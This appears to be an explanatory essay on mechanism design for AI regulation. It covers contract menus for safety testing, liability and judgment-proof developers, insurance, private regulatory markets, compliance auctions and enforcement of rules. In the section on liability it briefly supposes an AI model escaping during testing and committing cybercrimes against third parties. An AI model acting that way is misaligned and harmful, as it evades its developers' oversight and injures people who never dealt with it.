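The mediator can get these eager traders to be honest only by giving them a better deal or making their lies less profitable. The best plan that treats the two sides alike does both. When exactly one trader is eager, that trader gets the whole gain from trade, but the mediator allows the trade only five times in six. An eager seller expects $33.33 whether honest or lying, while a seller who values the object at $80 makes no profit. The plan prevents a worthwhile trade in one meeting out of twelve. By the revelation principle, no other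 bargaining procedure that treats the two sides alike can avoid this loss.

The eager seller's profit is partly an information rent, a gain players get because they could pretend to be another type. A mechanism designer has to give these players at least what they could get by lying, or they will lie. The designer can reduce the rent by making the other type's deal less attractive, but this usually means giving up something of value, such as the trades that Myerson's mediator blocks.

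### A menu for developers

A regulator faces this problem when it does not know how much testing costs a developer. Suppose the regulator pays developers to test their models, with the following benefits to the public and costs to developers.

| | Basic test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the public | 8 | 14 |
| Cost to a low-cost developer | 2 | 4 |
| Cost to a high-cost developer | 4 | 9 |

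A regulator that knew each developer's costs would buy the thorough test from both types, paying 4 to a low-cost developer and 9 to a high-cost one. The public's net benefit would be 10 from the low-cost developer and 5 from the high-cost one. But if the regulator asked developers for their costs and reimbursed whatever they reported, low-cost developers would report 9 and make a profit of 5.

The regulator can instead offer every developer a choice of two contracts, a basic test for 4 or a thorough test for 6. The next table shows the developers' profits.

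| | Basic test for 4 | Thorough test for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost developer | 2 | 2 |
| High-cost developer | 0 | −3 |

The high-cost developer takes the basic contract. The low-cost developer is indifferent between the two contracts, so a tiny bonus makes it choose the thorough test. Each type picks the contract meant for it, so the regulator learns the developer's costs from the choice.

The low-cost developer keeps a rent of 2 because it could make that much by taking the basic contract. The regulator also settles for a basic test from the high-cost developer, although a thorough test would have been worth 1 more after costs. Paying 9 for that thorough test would mean paying low-cost developers 9 too, which would raise their rent from 2 to 5. David Baron and Myerson analysed the same trade-off in 1982 for a regulator that does not know a monopolist's costs. As the prize committee describes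 their result, the best policy balances reducing the firm's rent against encouraging it to produce an efficient amount.

Whether the menu is the regulator's best offer depends on how common each type is. The regulator could instead pay 9 for a thorough test, which both types would accept, or 4, which only low-cost developers would accept.

| Offer | Net benefit from a low-cost developer | Net benefit from a high-cost developer |
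|---|---|---|
| Menu of two contracts | 8 | 4 |
| Thorough test for 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Thorough test for 4 | 10 | 0 |

The menu is best on average if between a quarter and two-thirds of developers have low costs. If fewer do, the regulator should pay everyone 9. If more do, it should pay 4 and go without tests from the high-cost developers.

A regulator that doesn't know how risky each model is needs a different menu. Suppose each developer knows whether its model has a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of causing a serious incident. Each developer can either release its model now and pay 100 if there is an incident, or first take an independent test that costs it 10, including the delay. Releasing now would cost the safer developer 1 on average and the riskier developer 20, so only the riskier developer takes the test. Any penalty between 50 and 1,000 would separate the two types, so the regulator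 needs only a rough idea of the risks.

This menu fails if developers don't know their own risks or cannot pay the penalty. A riskier developer with only 40 to lose would expect to pay 8, which is less than the cost of the test, so it would release the model immediately. The menu is therefore least reliable for harms much larger than a company's assets.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a menu of licences for a regulator that can observe only how a model performs on a sample of data. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which sets the maximum price it may charge based on the test results. The aim is that only compliant providers expect to earn back the fee, so non-compliant providers stay out.

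Singh and colleagues proved that such a menu exists only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. Convexity means that a random mixture of non-compliant models must also count as non-compliant. Suppose a rule requires at least 75 per cent accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95 per cent for the first group and 65 per cent for the second, and another model has these scores reversed. Both fail, but a provider that switches between them at random scores 80 per cent for each group and passes. The regulator cannot exclude this provider without also excluding an honest one with the same results. Checklists in which a model must pass every item often have this flaw. The theorem assumes that providers know how their models perform and respond rationally to expected profits.

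Tshilidzi Marwala proposes a simpler method in United Nations University's *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance* (2026), based on the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Developers would disclose their models' risks and suggest ways to evaluate them, and the regulator would choose the strictest evaluation. Marwala argues that honesty would then be a developer's best strategy. The analogy is weaker than it looks because the regulator, unlike a child who can see both pieces of cake, cannot see a risk the developer has left out. A developer could also limit its suggestions to tests it expects to pass. The method would work better if the regulator could add its own tests or had another source of information about the risks.

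### What the designer has to know

The main objection to these rules is that the designer must already know a great deal. To set the menu of tests, the regulator must know both types' costs. If a high-cost developer's basic test costs 5, not the 4 the regulator assumed, that developer will refuse both contracts. The regulator could guard against this by paying 1 more for each test, but it would then pay every developer more.

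Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, shows that some classic mechanisms are fragile. In one example, two bidders have identical values for an object half the time and unrelated values, between 0 and 1, the rest of the time. The seller charges the winner its full reported value and makes both bidders take a side bet. Each receives 1 if their reports match and pays 1 if they differ. Honest bidders break even on the bet, while a liar's report almost never matches, so everyone is honest and the seller takes the entire gain from the sale. But if matches are even slightly rarer than the seller thinks, honest bidders lose money on average and do not take part. Carroll notes that the economists who developed such schemes were commenting on modelling methods and did not recommend the schemes for practical use.

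In another of Carroll's examples, a product is worth 60 to a buyer if its quality is high and 40 if it is low. The buyer and seller can both see the quality, but a court cannot. The buyer and seller want a price of 30 for high quality and 20 for low. The buyer reports the quality, and the seller may challenge a report of low quality. If the seller does, the buyer pays a large fine and may then buy the product for 55, which is worthwhile only if the quality is high. The threat of a challenge should keep the buyer honest. But Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that a small chance of misjudging the quality can undo this. A seller who sees high quality but hears a report of low quality cannot tell who made the mistake, so the seller hesitates to challenge, and the buyer has less reason to be honest.

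The economist Robert Wilson argued that theory would approach reality only by repeatedly weakening its assumptions about what everyone knows. Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), asked when a mechanism can work whatever the players believe about one another. In some settings, including those with unrestricted payments, this is possible only if each player would still want to be honest after learning everyone else's information, as long as the others were honest too. VCG mechanisms meet this standard. This result can fail when the budget has to balance, so some of the testing centre's deficit problem remains.

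Other researchers drop the assumption that the designer knows how likely each type is. In *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, Guo and Shmaya (2019) study a regulator that knows only the range of values consumers place on a product. The regulator chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between what it could have achieved with full information and what it achieves.

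Suppose a regulator that cares only about consumers sets a price cap of k on a product that no consumer values at more than 10. If production is free and everyone values the product at 10, the firm charges k, and consumers lose k compared with the ideal. If the firm has a fixed cost of k, it may not produce, and consumers lose the 10 − k they could have gained. A cap of 5 minimizes the larger of these two losses. Guo and Shmaya proved that no other policy, even one that uses taxes and subsidies, has a lower worst-case regret, meaning the largest possible loss compared with the ideal. The regulator can set this cap without knowing how likely different costs and consumer values are, but consumers may lose as much as 5, half of the highest possible value.

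The same test favours the menu of safety tests. With full information, the regulator would get 10 from a low-cost developer and 5 from a high-cost one. The menu falls short of these amounts by 2 and 1, so its worst-case regret is 2, while each of the two single offers has a worst-case regret of 5. A regulator that does not know how common each type is could therefore reasonably choose the menu. A more cautious regulator might instead want the highest guaranteed benefit. It would then pay everyone 9, which yields 5 from either type. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, explains that such criteria generally select different mechanisms because they protect against different losses. To choose a criterion, the regulator has to judge which mistakes matter most.

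Someone other than the designer may also set the criterion. In *Robust Procurement*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2025) study an official who has a view of suppliers' likely costs but needs approval from an authority that insists on the best worst-case guarantee. This requirement leads the official to buy less from suppliers with intermediate costs and sometimes more from those with high costs.

Robust design also undermines the revelation principle. The clerk who bids on the developers' behalf has to know how each type would have bid, which depends on how common the other types are. If the developers know how common each type is but the clerk doesn't, they can adjust their bids in ways the clerk cannot. Hartline shows how much this can matter when a buyer and a seller bargain over an object. If chance decides which of them names a take-it-or-leave-it price, the procedure always achieves at least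 half the gains of the best mechanism tailored to the distribution of their values. Without a subsidy, no mechanism in which traders honestly report their values can guarantee any fixed fraction of those gains. A regulator that knows less than the firms it oversees may therefore do better by letting them make offers than by asking them to report everything.

These results weaken the objection about knowledge, although the designer still needs to know some limits, such as the highest value a consumer might place on a product. They do less to answer the objection about commitment, because they assume that the designer will stick to the mechanism after learning from it. Suppose the regulator buys tests twice. A low-cost developer that picks the thorough test the first time makes a profit of 2, but the regulator then knows its costs and will offer only 4 for the next one, leaving it no profit.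 If the developer picks the basic test first, it also makes 2 but keeps its costs secret, so it can make at least 2 more the second time. It will therefore hide its low costs unless a law, a contract or the regulator's reputation prevents the regulator from using what it learns.

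## Incentives when conduct cannot be observed

Even a regulator that knew every developer's costs and risks would have trouble seeing how carefully each developer works. It can check that a developer ran a safety test, but not how hard the staff looked for problems. This is a case of moral hazard. The usual remedy is to reward or punish people for results, which others can observe. A simple model shows how large the rewards and punishments have to be.

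### The price of care

Myerson takes the model from the economist Jean Tirole. A manager runs a project that succeeds with probability p_H if the manager is careful and with a lower probability, p_L, if the manager is careless. Carelessness gives the manager a private benefit worth B, such as an easier life. The owner sees only whether the project succeeded. The manager receives a wage w if the project succeeds and forfeits assets worth A if it fails.

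A careful manager expects to gain p_H w − (1 − p_H)A, and a careless one B + p_L w − (1 − p_L)A. Care is therefore at least as good for the manager if

p_H w − (1 − p_H)A ≥ B + p_L w − (1 − p_L)A,

which simplifies to

w + A ≥ B / (p_H − p_L).

For the manager to take care, their gain from success over failure must be at least as large as their benefit from carelessness divided by the amount that care raises the chance of success.

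Suppose p_H = 0.9, p_L = 0.5, B = 2 and A = 1. Then w + A must be at least 2 / 0.4 = 5, so the lowest wage that induces care is 4. At that wage, a careful manager expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5. A careless one expects 2 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, so the manager gains nothing from carelessness. The 3.5 is a rent, because the project's costs already include payment for the manager's time. It resembles the information rent of a low-cost developer, but it comes from the manager's ability to misbehave rather than from private information.

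This rent can prevent worthwhile projects. If the project costs 15 and returns 20 when it succeeds, a careful manager produces an expected surplus of 3. After paying a rent of 3.5, the owner would lose 0.5 on average and so does not fund it. A manager with assets of 2 needs a wage of only 3 and earns a rent of 2.5, so the project goes ahead. A manager with assets of 4.5 earns no rent.

Punishment can replace wealth as an incentive. If failure also brought the manager a punishment as bad as losing 3.5, a wage of 0.5 would be enough and there would be no rent. But even careful managers fail one time in ten, and their suffering benefits nobody. Myerson concludes that a socialist state that keeps everyone's wealth modest must accept some inequality, coercion or inefficiency.

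Rare failures make the problem much harder. Suppose failure is a disaster that happens in 1 of every 1,000 projects with care and in 10 of every 1,000 without it. The difference p_H − p_L is then only 0.009, so w + A must be at least 222 instead of 5. Careful and careless managers will usually have the same clean record, so a manager must lose a great deal when a failure does happen.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

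Tort law, under which victims can sue for harm, puts a developer's assets at risk in a similar way. Suppose a new model could cause $1 billion of damage, and taking care costs the developer $10 million and lowers the chance of that damage from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Care then reduces the expected damage by $20 million, so a developer liable for all the damage would take care.

A developer with only $400 million cannot lose more than that. Taking care reduces its expected loss by 2 per cent of $400 million, or $8 million, which is less than the $10 million that care costs. By the manager's condition, the developer must have at least $10 million / 0.02 = $500 million at stake for care to be worth the cost. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses accidents caused by parties like this one, which cannot pay all they would owe if they lost in court.

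The same developer also releases models that it should withhold. If it releases a model without care, it expects to pay 3 per cent of $400 million, or $12 million, so it would release one that earns it $15 million. But the expected damage from that release is $30 million. Even a careful release would cost $20 million in precautions and expected damage, more than the model earns.

A firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, which makes care slightly cheaper for it. In the example, this small offset lowers the minimum stake from $500 million to $495 million. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, traces the point to the economist T. Randolph Beard and adds that the offset matters least for rare harms.

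Trout also argues that liability matters more when the victims are not customers. A chatbot's developer has a commercial reason to improve its advice, because customers who get bad advice can switch to another chatbot. But if a model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, the victims may never have done business with its developer.

### Bonds, insurance and safety rules

A government could require every developer to own at least $500 million or post a bond of that size. Any developer that met the requirement would take care. But Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements*, points out that such rules also shut out some poorer firms whose activities would do more good than harm. A start-up with $400 million and a model worth $50 million to it would be one. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, found that banning judgment-proof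 parties altogether can be the best policy when care reduces the size of an accident instead of its probability.

Compulsory insurance lets poorer firms take part. Suppose an insurer covers the full $1 billion in damage and sets premiums equal to the expected damage. If the insurer can observe how much care developers take, it charges careful ones $10 million and careless ones $30 million. Spending $10 million on care then saves a developer $20 million in premiums, however small its assets.

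If the insurer cannot observe care, it has to charge every developer the same premium. No developer then gains by being careful, so the premium is $30 million. This can be worse than having no insurance. Without insurance, a developer with $600 million would take care to protect its own assets, because doing so saves it $12 million. Full cover removes that reason. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found more generally that insurance requirements tend to strengthen incentives when insurers can observe care and weaken them when they cannot. Whether or not the insurer can observe care, the premium still stops the release that would have earned only $15 million.

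Insurers can inspect customers to make their care easier to observe, refuse cover to those who ignore safety standards, and leave part of each loss with the customer. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, including one in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles withstand crashes. Critics cite cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information.

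Direct safety rules apply regardless of a firm's assets and take effect before anyone is hurt. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends them as a complement to tort law, which applies only after harm occurs. However, inspectors can enforce only what they can check. They can confirm that a developer ran a required test, but not that its staff were curious about an odd result. Liability gives the developer a reason to care about the odd result too, provided the developer has enough to lose.

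### The debate over AI liability

Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, considered a liability of $20 billion, which he estimates is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Using mid-2025 figures, he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money from investors. These companies' finances change quickly, so his method is more useful than his list. Even the richest companies could be judgment-proof for a disaster costing trillions of dollars, and no commercial insurer could cover the rest.

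Existing insurance policies cover little of this risk. According to Trout, they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, preferably through one specialised insurer that the major developers own together. Such an insurer would not have to undercut rivals, and its owners would pay for one another's accidents. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring with a company it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk.

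Trout thinks competition between developers, overconfidence and the temptation to rely on others' safety research may distort the largest firms' decisions more than limited assets do. If he is right, making the largest developers fully liable would help but would not be enough.

Several American politicians want to increase liability. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This could matter in the example of the $1 billion harm. If victims won only half of their cases, a developer would take care only if it had $1 billion at stake, rather than $500 million. But even if suing were easier, victims could not recover more money than the developer has.

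Criminal penalties can affect people with few assets. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under civil and criminal law. The criminal penalties correspond to the punishment in Myerson's model and have the same drawback if courts cannot tell bad luck from carelessness.

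Senators have also discussed a direct safety rule. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) says the commerce secretary could be given the power to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the negotiators also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, and that their draft would override state AI laws.

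On the other side of the debate, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who join a system of private oversight be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. They would still have other legal duties, including those under consumer protection law. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* (Hadfield and Freedman) describes an Ohio bill that offers weaker protection. A developer verified by a licensed organisation would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, but a victim could still try to prove otherwise.

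Full protection encourages more care than liability alone if the overseer is good at detecting carelessness, but less if the overseer is poor at it. Suppose the harm in the $1 billion example comes from users' misuse, and careful developers always earn a certificate that protects them from claims. Careless developers sometimes fail to earn one but can still release their models. The developer with $600 million, which would take care under ordinary liability, now does so only if the overseer catches at least 56 per cent of careless developers. The developer with $400 million, which would not take care under ordinary liability, now does so if the overseer catches at least 83 per cent.

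However, private oversight cannot simply replace liability. Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers cannot price AI risks until the law settles who is responsible for harm, and that an overseer's findings have no consequences without liability.

### Regulators that compete for customers

Private overseers could also act as regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the results they want and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and any that missed the government's target could lose its licence.

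In one example, a government wants to stop people from using AI models to make biological weapons. It would appoint experts to license red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find ways around its safeguards. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its methods justify high confidence in the models it approves. Developers would have to hire a licensed company by a set date.

Hadfield and Clark, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, think licensed private regulators would attract more talent and investment to regulation than governments can. They also think elected governments, not companies, would still make value judgements such as how much risk to accept. Officials might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 developers. A regulator could work in several countries, with each country deciding whether to license it.

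Developers may prefer lenient regulators. The manager's condition shows how much a regulator must stand to lose to stay strict. Suppose leniency brings a regulator extra business worth 2, and strict regulators pass a government audit 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for lenient ones. Losing the licence must then cost the regulator at least 5. Competition makes this harder because it lowers the profits that make a licence worth keeping. The government might have to limit the number of licences or require each regulator to post a bond.

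Hadfield and Clark recognise the danger and hope that regulators will expose rivals that cheat. They also note that credit rating agencies faced neither liability for their errors nor formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and that the American aviation authority's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes. Both cases suggest that a regulatory market needs a well-funded government supervisor.

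The supervisor also needs results it can measure. Officials can count self-driving car crashes and compare the regulators that oversee the cars. But biological attacks are so rare that a lenient regulator's record would probably look as good as a strict one's. If strict regulators passed 99.9 per cent of audits and lenient ones 99 per cent, a licence would have to be worth 222. Hadfield and Clark's experts would avoid this problem by judging the regulators' methods, but they would need enough skill to spot what the regulators had missed.

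Frontier models are also a difficult case because, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge, two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for products with many makers and frequent, measurable accidents.

### Developers that compete on compliance

In a regulatory market, developers that meet the target have no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewarding those that do. A single regulator sets a minimum compliance score and bars any model below it. It then pairs the remaining models at random and gives a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the developer of the higher-scoring model in each pair. This is an all-pay auction because each developer's bid is what it spends on safety, which it cannot recover whether it wins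 or loses.

Under a plain threshold, a developer spends just enough to pass, or stays out if passing costs more than releasing the model is worth. The bonus changes this. If p is the cost of passing, v is the value of the bonus to a developer and F(v) is the share of rivals who value it less, the developer's equilibrium spending is

b = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz.

The second term is the developer's expected bonus. The third is the part of that bonus the developer keeps as profit instead of spending on compliance.

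To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose passing costs 0.25 and developers' values for the bonus are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The formula then becomes b = 0.25 + v², so a developer that values the bonus at 0.4 spends 0.41. The table shows what happens if that developer spends more or less while its rivals follow the formula.

| Spending above the threshold | Chance of winning | Expected bonus | Expected gain |
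|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.16 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.15 |

In simulations, Bornstein and colleagues found that, compared with a plain threshold, the auction raised participants' spending on compliance and their participation by up to about 20 and 15 per cent respectively. These figures come from assumed distributions of values, not from the behaviour of real companies. The comparison also favours the auction, because only the auction offers a bonus. A regulator with the same budget could subsidise every developer that passes, which would also raise participation.

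One assumption in the model is that spending more produces a better score. Bornstein and colleagues tested this by training image classifiers with different shares of data from a minority group. As that share rose from 5 to 50 per cent, a measure of unfairness between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. The result supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, but safety against rare disasters may not improve so steadily with spending.

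Measurement error weakens the auction because it makes the bonus partly a matter of luck. If the regulator ranked one pair in four the wrong way round, the developer in the table would spend only 0.08 above the threshold, half as much as before. With a plain threshold, developers might respond to error by aiming higher to avoid failing by bad luck, or they might decide that taking part was no longer worthwhile.

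A test that developers can game is a more serious problem, since the bonus then rewards high scores whether or not the models are safer. Bornstein and colleagues assume that developers and the regulator test models on the same kind of data, and they leave the design of a realistic evaluation to future work. They suggest giving the regulator access to the models and using audits and the threat of legal action to keep developers honest.

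With only one regulator, developers cannot shop around for a lenient one. If private regulators ran competing auctions, each could attract developers by lowering its threshold, and developers would cut their spending by the amount this saved them. Regulators would find it harder to weaken the bonus, because marking everyone generously does not change who ranks higher. Developers could weaken it themselves by agreeing to spend only enough to pass, which would give each an even chance of the bonus at no extra cost, but any of them could then win for certain by secretly spending slightly more.

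## When a rule is enforced

Mechanism designers usually assume that players choose only among permitted strategies. A bidder in an auction model can bid high or low but cannot bribe the auctioneer. Real players can break rules, so a legislature that has written a good rule must still get people to follow it.

### The legal game and the true game

Hurwicz's legal game is the one lawmakers want people to play. The true game also includes every illegal strategy a player could carry out, and its outcome function covers the consequences of those strategies. In Myerson's chess example, either player could reach across the board and grab the other's king at any time. The rules of chess do not include this move, but it exists in the larger game of life, where it would damage the player's reputation.

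Suppose a law requires both AI developers to test their models. Testing is the only strategy in the legal game, so "both test" is its only possible result and therefore its Nash equilibrium. In the true game, each developer can still skip the test. If nobody checks, the payoffs are the same as before the law, so both skip.

Hurwicz argues that a Nash equilibrium can still need enforcement, because a player who cannot gain by switching to another legal strategy may gain from an illegal one. Some economists argue that it needs no enforcement because no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but they compare the equilibrium strategy only with other legal strategies.

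The argument also assumes that someone will deliver the outcomes the rules provide for. Hurwicz's example is Social Security, the American public pension system. To pay pensions, the government needs funding and an agency that can check who is entitled to what. He calls this wider task implementation, and it can fail even when everyone obeys the law. If a testing law guaranteed quick approval to developers that pass, but the regulator had no staff to process applications, developers that tested would wait as long as before.

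### Two tests of enforcement

Let Cᵢ be player i's legal strategies and Dᵢ all of that player's feasible ones. Under the strong test that Hurwicz describes, a legal strategy must dominate every illegal one. For each player i and each illegal strategy dᵢ, there must be a legal strategy cᵢ such that

Uᵢ(cᵢ, d₋ᵢ) > Uᵢ(dᵢ, d₋ᵢ) for every d₋ᵢ in D₋ᵢ,

where d₋ᵢ stands for whatever the other players do, legal or not.

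Hurwicz considered this too demanding, because people who normally obey the law may not want to when everyone else is breaking it. Myerson therefore proposed a weaker test, which asks only what a player would do if the others kept to the law. For each illegal strategy dᵢ and each combination c₋ᵢ of legal strategies by the others, there must be a legal strategy cᵢ such that

Uᵢ(cᵢ, c₋ᵢ) > Uᵢ(dᵢ, c₋ᵢ).

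Game theorists call such a set of legal strategies a curb set, short for "closed under rational behaviour". Players who expect everyone else to stay inside the set have no reason to leave it.

Suppose a regulator has a 0.25 chance of detecting when one of the two developers skips a test, and fines every developer it catches. The expected penalty for skipping is the chance of being caught and fined, 0.25, multiplied by the size of the fine. Testing still gives a developer a payoff of 3 if the rival tests and 0 if the rival skips.

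| Fine | Expected penalty | Payoff from skipping if the rival tests | Payoff from skipping if the rival skips | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 2 | Both skip |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Both test, or both skip |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Both test |

A fine of 10 passes the strong test because it makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine of 6 passes only Myerson's test, which is weaker. To pass Myerson's test, the expected penalty must exceed 1, which requires a fine of more than 4. To pass the strong test, it must exceed 2, which requires a fine of more than 8.

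With a fine of 6, the result depends on what the developers expect of each other. Suppose A believes that B will test with probability q. Testing then gives A an average of 3q, and skipping gives 2.5q + 0.5(1 − q), or 2q + 0.5. Testing is therefore better for A if q is above 50 per cent. This threshold is 75 per cent with a fine of 5 and 25 per cent with a fine of 7, so within this range a larger fine reduces how much the developers need to trust each other.

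A moderate fine does harm if each developer expects the other to skip testing. Both then skip and pay fines, so each gets 0.5 on average instead of the 2 it would have had without the law, and the public gets no more testing. A custom of skipping would even pass Myerson's test, because a developer that expects its rival to skip does better by skipping too.

According to Myerson, constitutions depend on expectations in the same way. Anyone could write a rival to the American constitution on a bigger piece of parchment and start acting on it. Others would punish this as treason, but only because they share an understanding of which document is the constitution. Under moderate enforcement, a regulator therefore has reason to shape expectations as well as set fines. For example, it could set the fine at 10 for the first year, which makes testing the dominant strategy. Once each developer expected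 the other to test, a fine of 6 would keep both testing.

Enforcement can also weaken when many people break a rule at once. Suppose the regulator can investigate only one case, so each developer's chance of being caught falls to 0.125 if both skip. With a fine of 10, a lone skipper still expects to lose 2.5, but two skippers expect to lose only 1.25 each. This makes "both skip" an equilibrium again, and the regulator would need a fine above 16 to remove it.

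### Detection and severity

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they would gain against the expected penalty. If only the expected penalty matters, a government can make up for a low chance of detection with a more severe punishment. A fine of 5 with a 50 per cent chance of detection and a fine of 250 with a 1 per cent chance both give an expected penalty of 2.5. Because inspectors cost money and a large fine costs little more to impose than a small one, the cheapest policy would seem to be to catch very few offenders and fine them heavily.

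Fines, like liability for accidents, are limited by what offenders can pay. If a developer's assets are worth 12, a 10 per cent chance of detection gives an expected penalty of at most 1.2, which passes only the weaker test. At a 1 per cent chance, the expected penalty is at most 0.12, so no fine would deter the developer. To make testing dominant for this developer, the regulator must catch more than one in six developers that skip testing.

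Wrongful fines also limit what enforcement can achieve. Suppose the regulator also fines 5 per cent of the developers that did test. With a fine of 10, testing costs a developer 0.5 in expected fines, so skipping adds only 2 to its expected penalty, and testing is no longer strictly better if the rival skips. A larger fine would restore the incentive, but it would also ruin some developers that did test.

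Very severe penalties can also encourage worse offences, as the economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970. If skipping a test and concealing a known danger both carry a fine of 250, a developer that has already skipped the test faces no further fine for concealing a danger it discovers later.

Finally, people may not respond only to the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. According to psychological research summarised in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), punishment works best when it is certain and immediate, and people get used to a punishment that never changes. The paper also explains that deterrence can partly undo itself, because when some offenders give up, crime may become more profitable for those who remain. In the developers' case, by contrast, getting one developer to test makes the other easier to deter, because skipping gains a developer 2 if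 its rival skips but only 1 if its rival tests.

### Five ways to enforce a rule

A fine from a public authority is only one way to make a breach unattractive.

| What enforces the rule | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Offenders feel guilt or shame | People who accept the rule and recognise their own breaches |
| The injured party | The victim retaliates or sues | A victim who knows who caused the harm and can act, and an offender with something to lose |
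| Peers | People in the same position criticise, fine or exclude the offender | Conduct that peers can see, and sanctions that are cheap to impose |
| A public authority | Officials inspect and punish | Money, information, legal powers and officials who do their duty |
| Physical design | A breach is impossible or sets off its own penalty | Control of the equipment, and a breach that a device can recognise |

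Conscience can enforce a rule even when nobody is watching. Hurwicz notes that some people never consider an illegal strategy, so their options in the true game are the same as in the legal game. But conscience varies from person to person, and a scrupulous developer gets a payoff of 0 if it tests while an unscrupulous rival skips testing. Conscience also fails when many people reject the rule. Hurwicz suggests Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as an example of a law that nobody managed to enforce effectively.

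Victims have a strong motive to act, but people harmed by an untested model may not know that it was involved. If a fraudster used such a model to write convincing emails, the victims would probably blame the fraudster and never learn that the model hadn't been tested.

Peers often know more than officials. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's award includes her finding that monitoring works better when insiders do it. Engineers at a rival company could probably tell whether a published test was serious. However, rivals may prefer to keep quiet if they also cut corners. A developer's easiest way to retaliate is also to skip its own test, which harms the public again.

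A public authority can act for victims who do not know they are victims, but it can make matters worse if it lacks resources. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes how many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local users' own rules lost their legal standing, and governments had neither the money nor the staff to monitor use. In practice, forests and fisheries that had been under local control became open to everyone. An AI regulator without enough inspectors could do similar damage if developers dropped a voluntary scheme that had been working.

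Hurwicz gives two examples of physical design. Some car parks have devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. Drivers can still use that exit, but the device punishes them every time without an inspector. Some tribes in what is now Washington State used to leave offenders on an island without a boat, too far out to swim back, which removed strategies from the true game altogether. Researchers who design rules for software agents call this kind of removal regimentation.

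A data centre could regiment AI releases by running only models whose files carry a digital signature from a licensed tester. A developer could not then release an untested model there, whatever it stood to gain. It might still get around the check by using another data centre or stealing the signing key, and a signature would not show whether the test was careful.

### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

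Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people can hold one another to an agreement without an outside authority. They compared agreements alone, punishment alone, and the two together. The figures below come from Ostrom's 1999 summary of these and related experiments.

Groups of eight played 20 to 30 rounds. In each round, every player divided tokens between two markets. One always paid 5 cents per token. The other represented a shared resource such as a fishery, and paid less per token the more tokens the group put in. The group would earn the most by investing 36 tokens in the shared market, which would then pay 14 cents per token, but any one player could gain by investing more. At the Nash equilibrium, the group invests 64 tokens there and earns only 7 cents on each. Its gain over putting those tokens in the fixed-rate market is then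 about 40 per cent of the maximum possible.

Groups whose players had 10 tokens each and could not communicate achieved 37 per cent, close to the prediction. Those with 25 tokens each achieved −3 per cent, much worse than predicted, and would have earned slightly more by ignoring the shared market. The predictions for individuals failed in both cases, as few players invested the equilibrium amount of 8 tokens. Most raised their investment until returns collapsed, cut back, and then raised it again.

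The experimenters then changed the rules. The table shows the results for groups with 25 tokens per player.

| What the players could do | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | −3% |
| Talk before each round | 62% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 39% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% |
| Agree on a plan and on their own fines (four groups) | 93% |
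| The same, but they adopted no agreement (two groups) | 56% |

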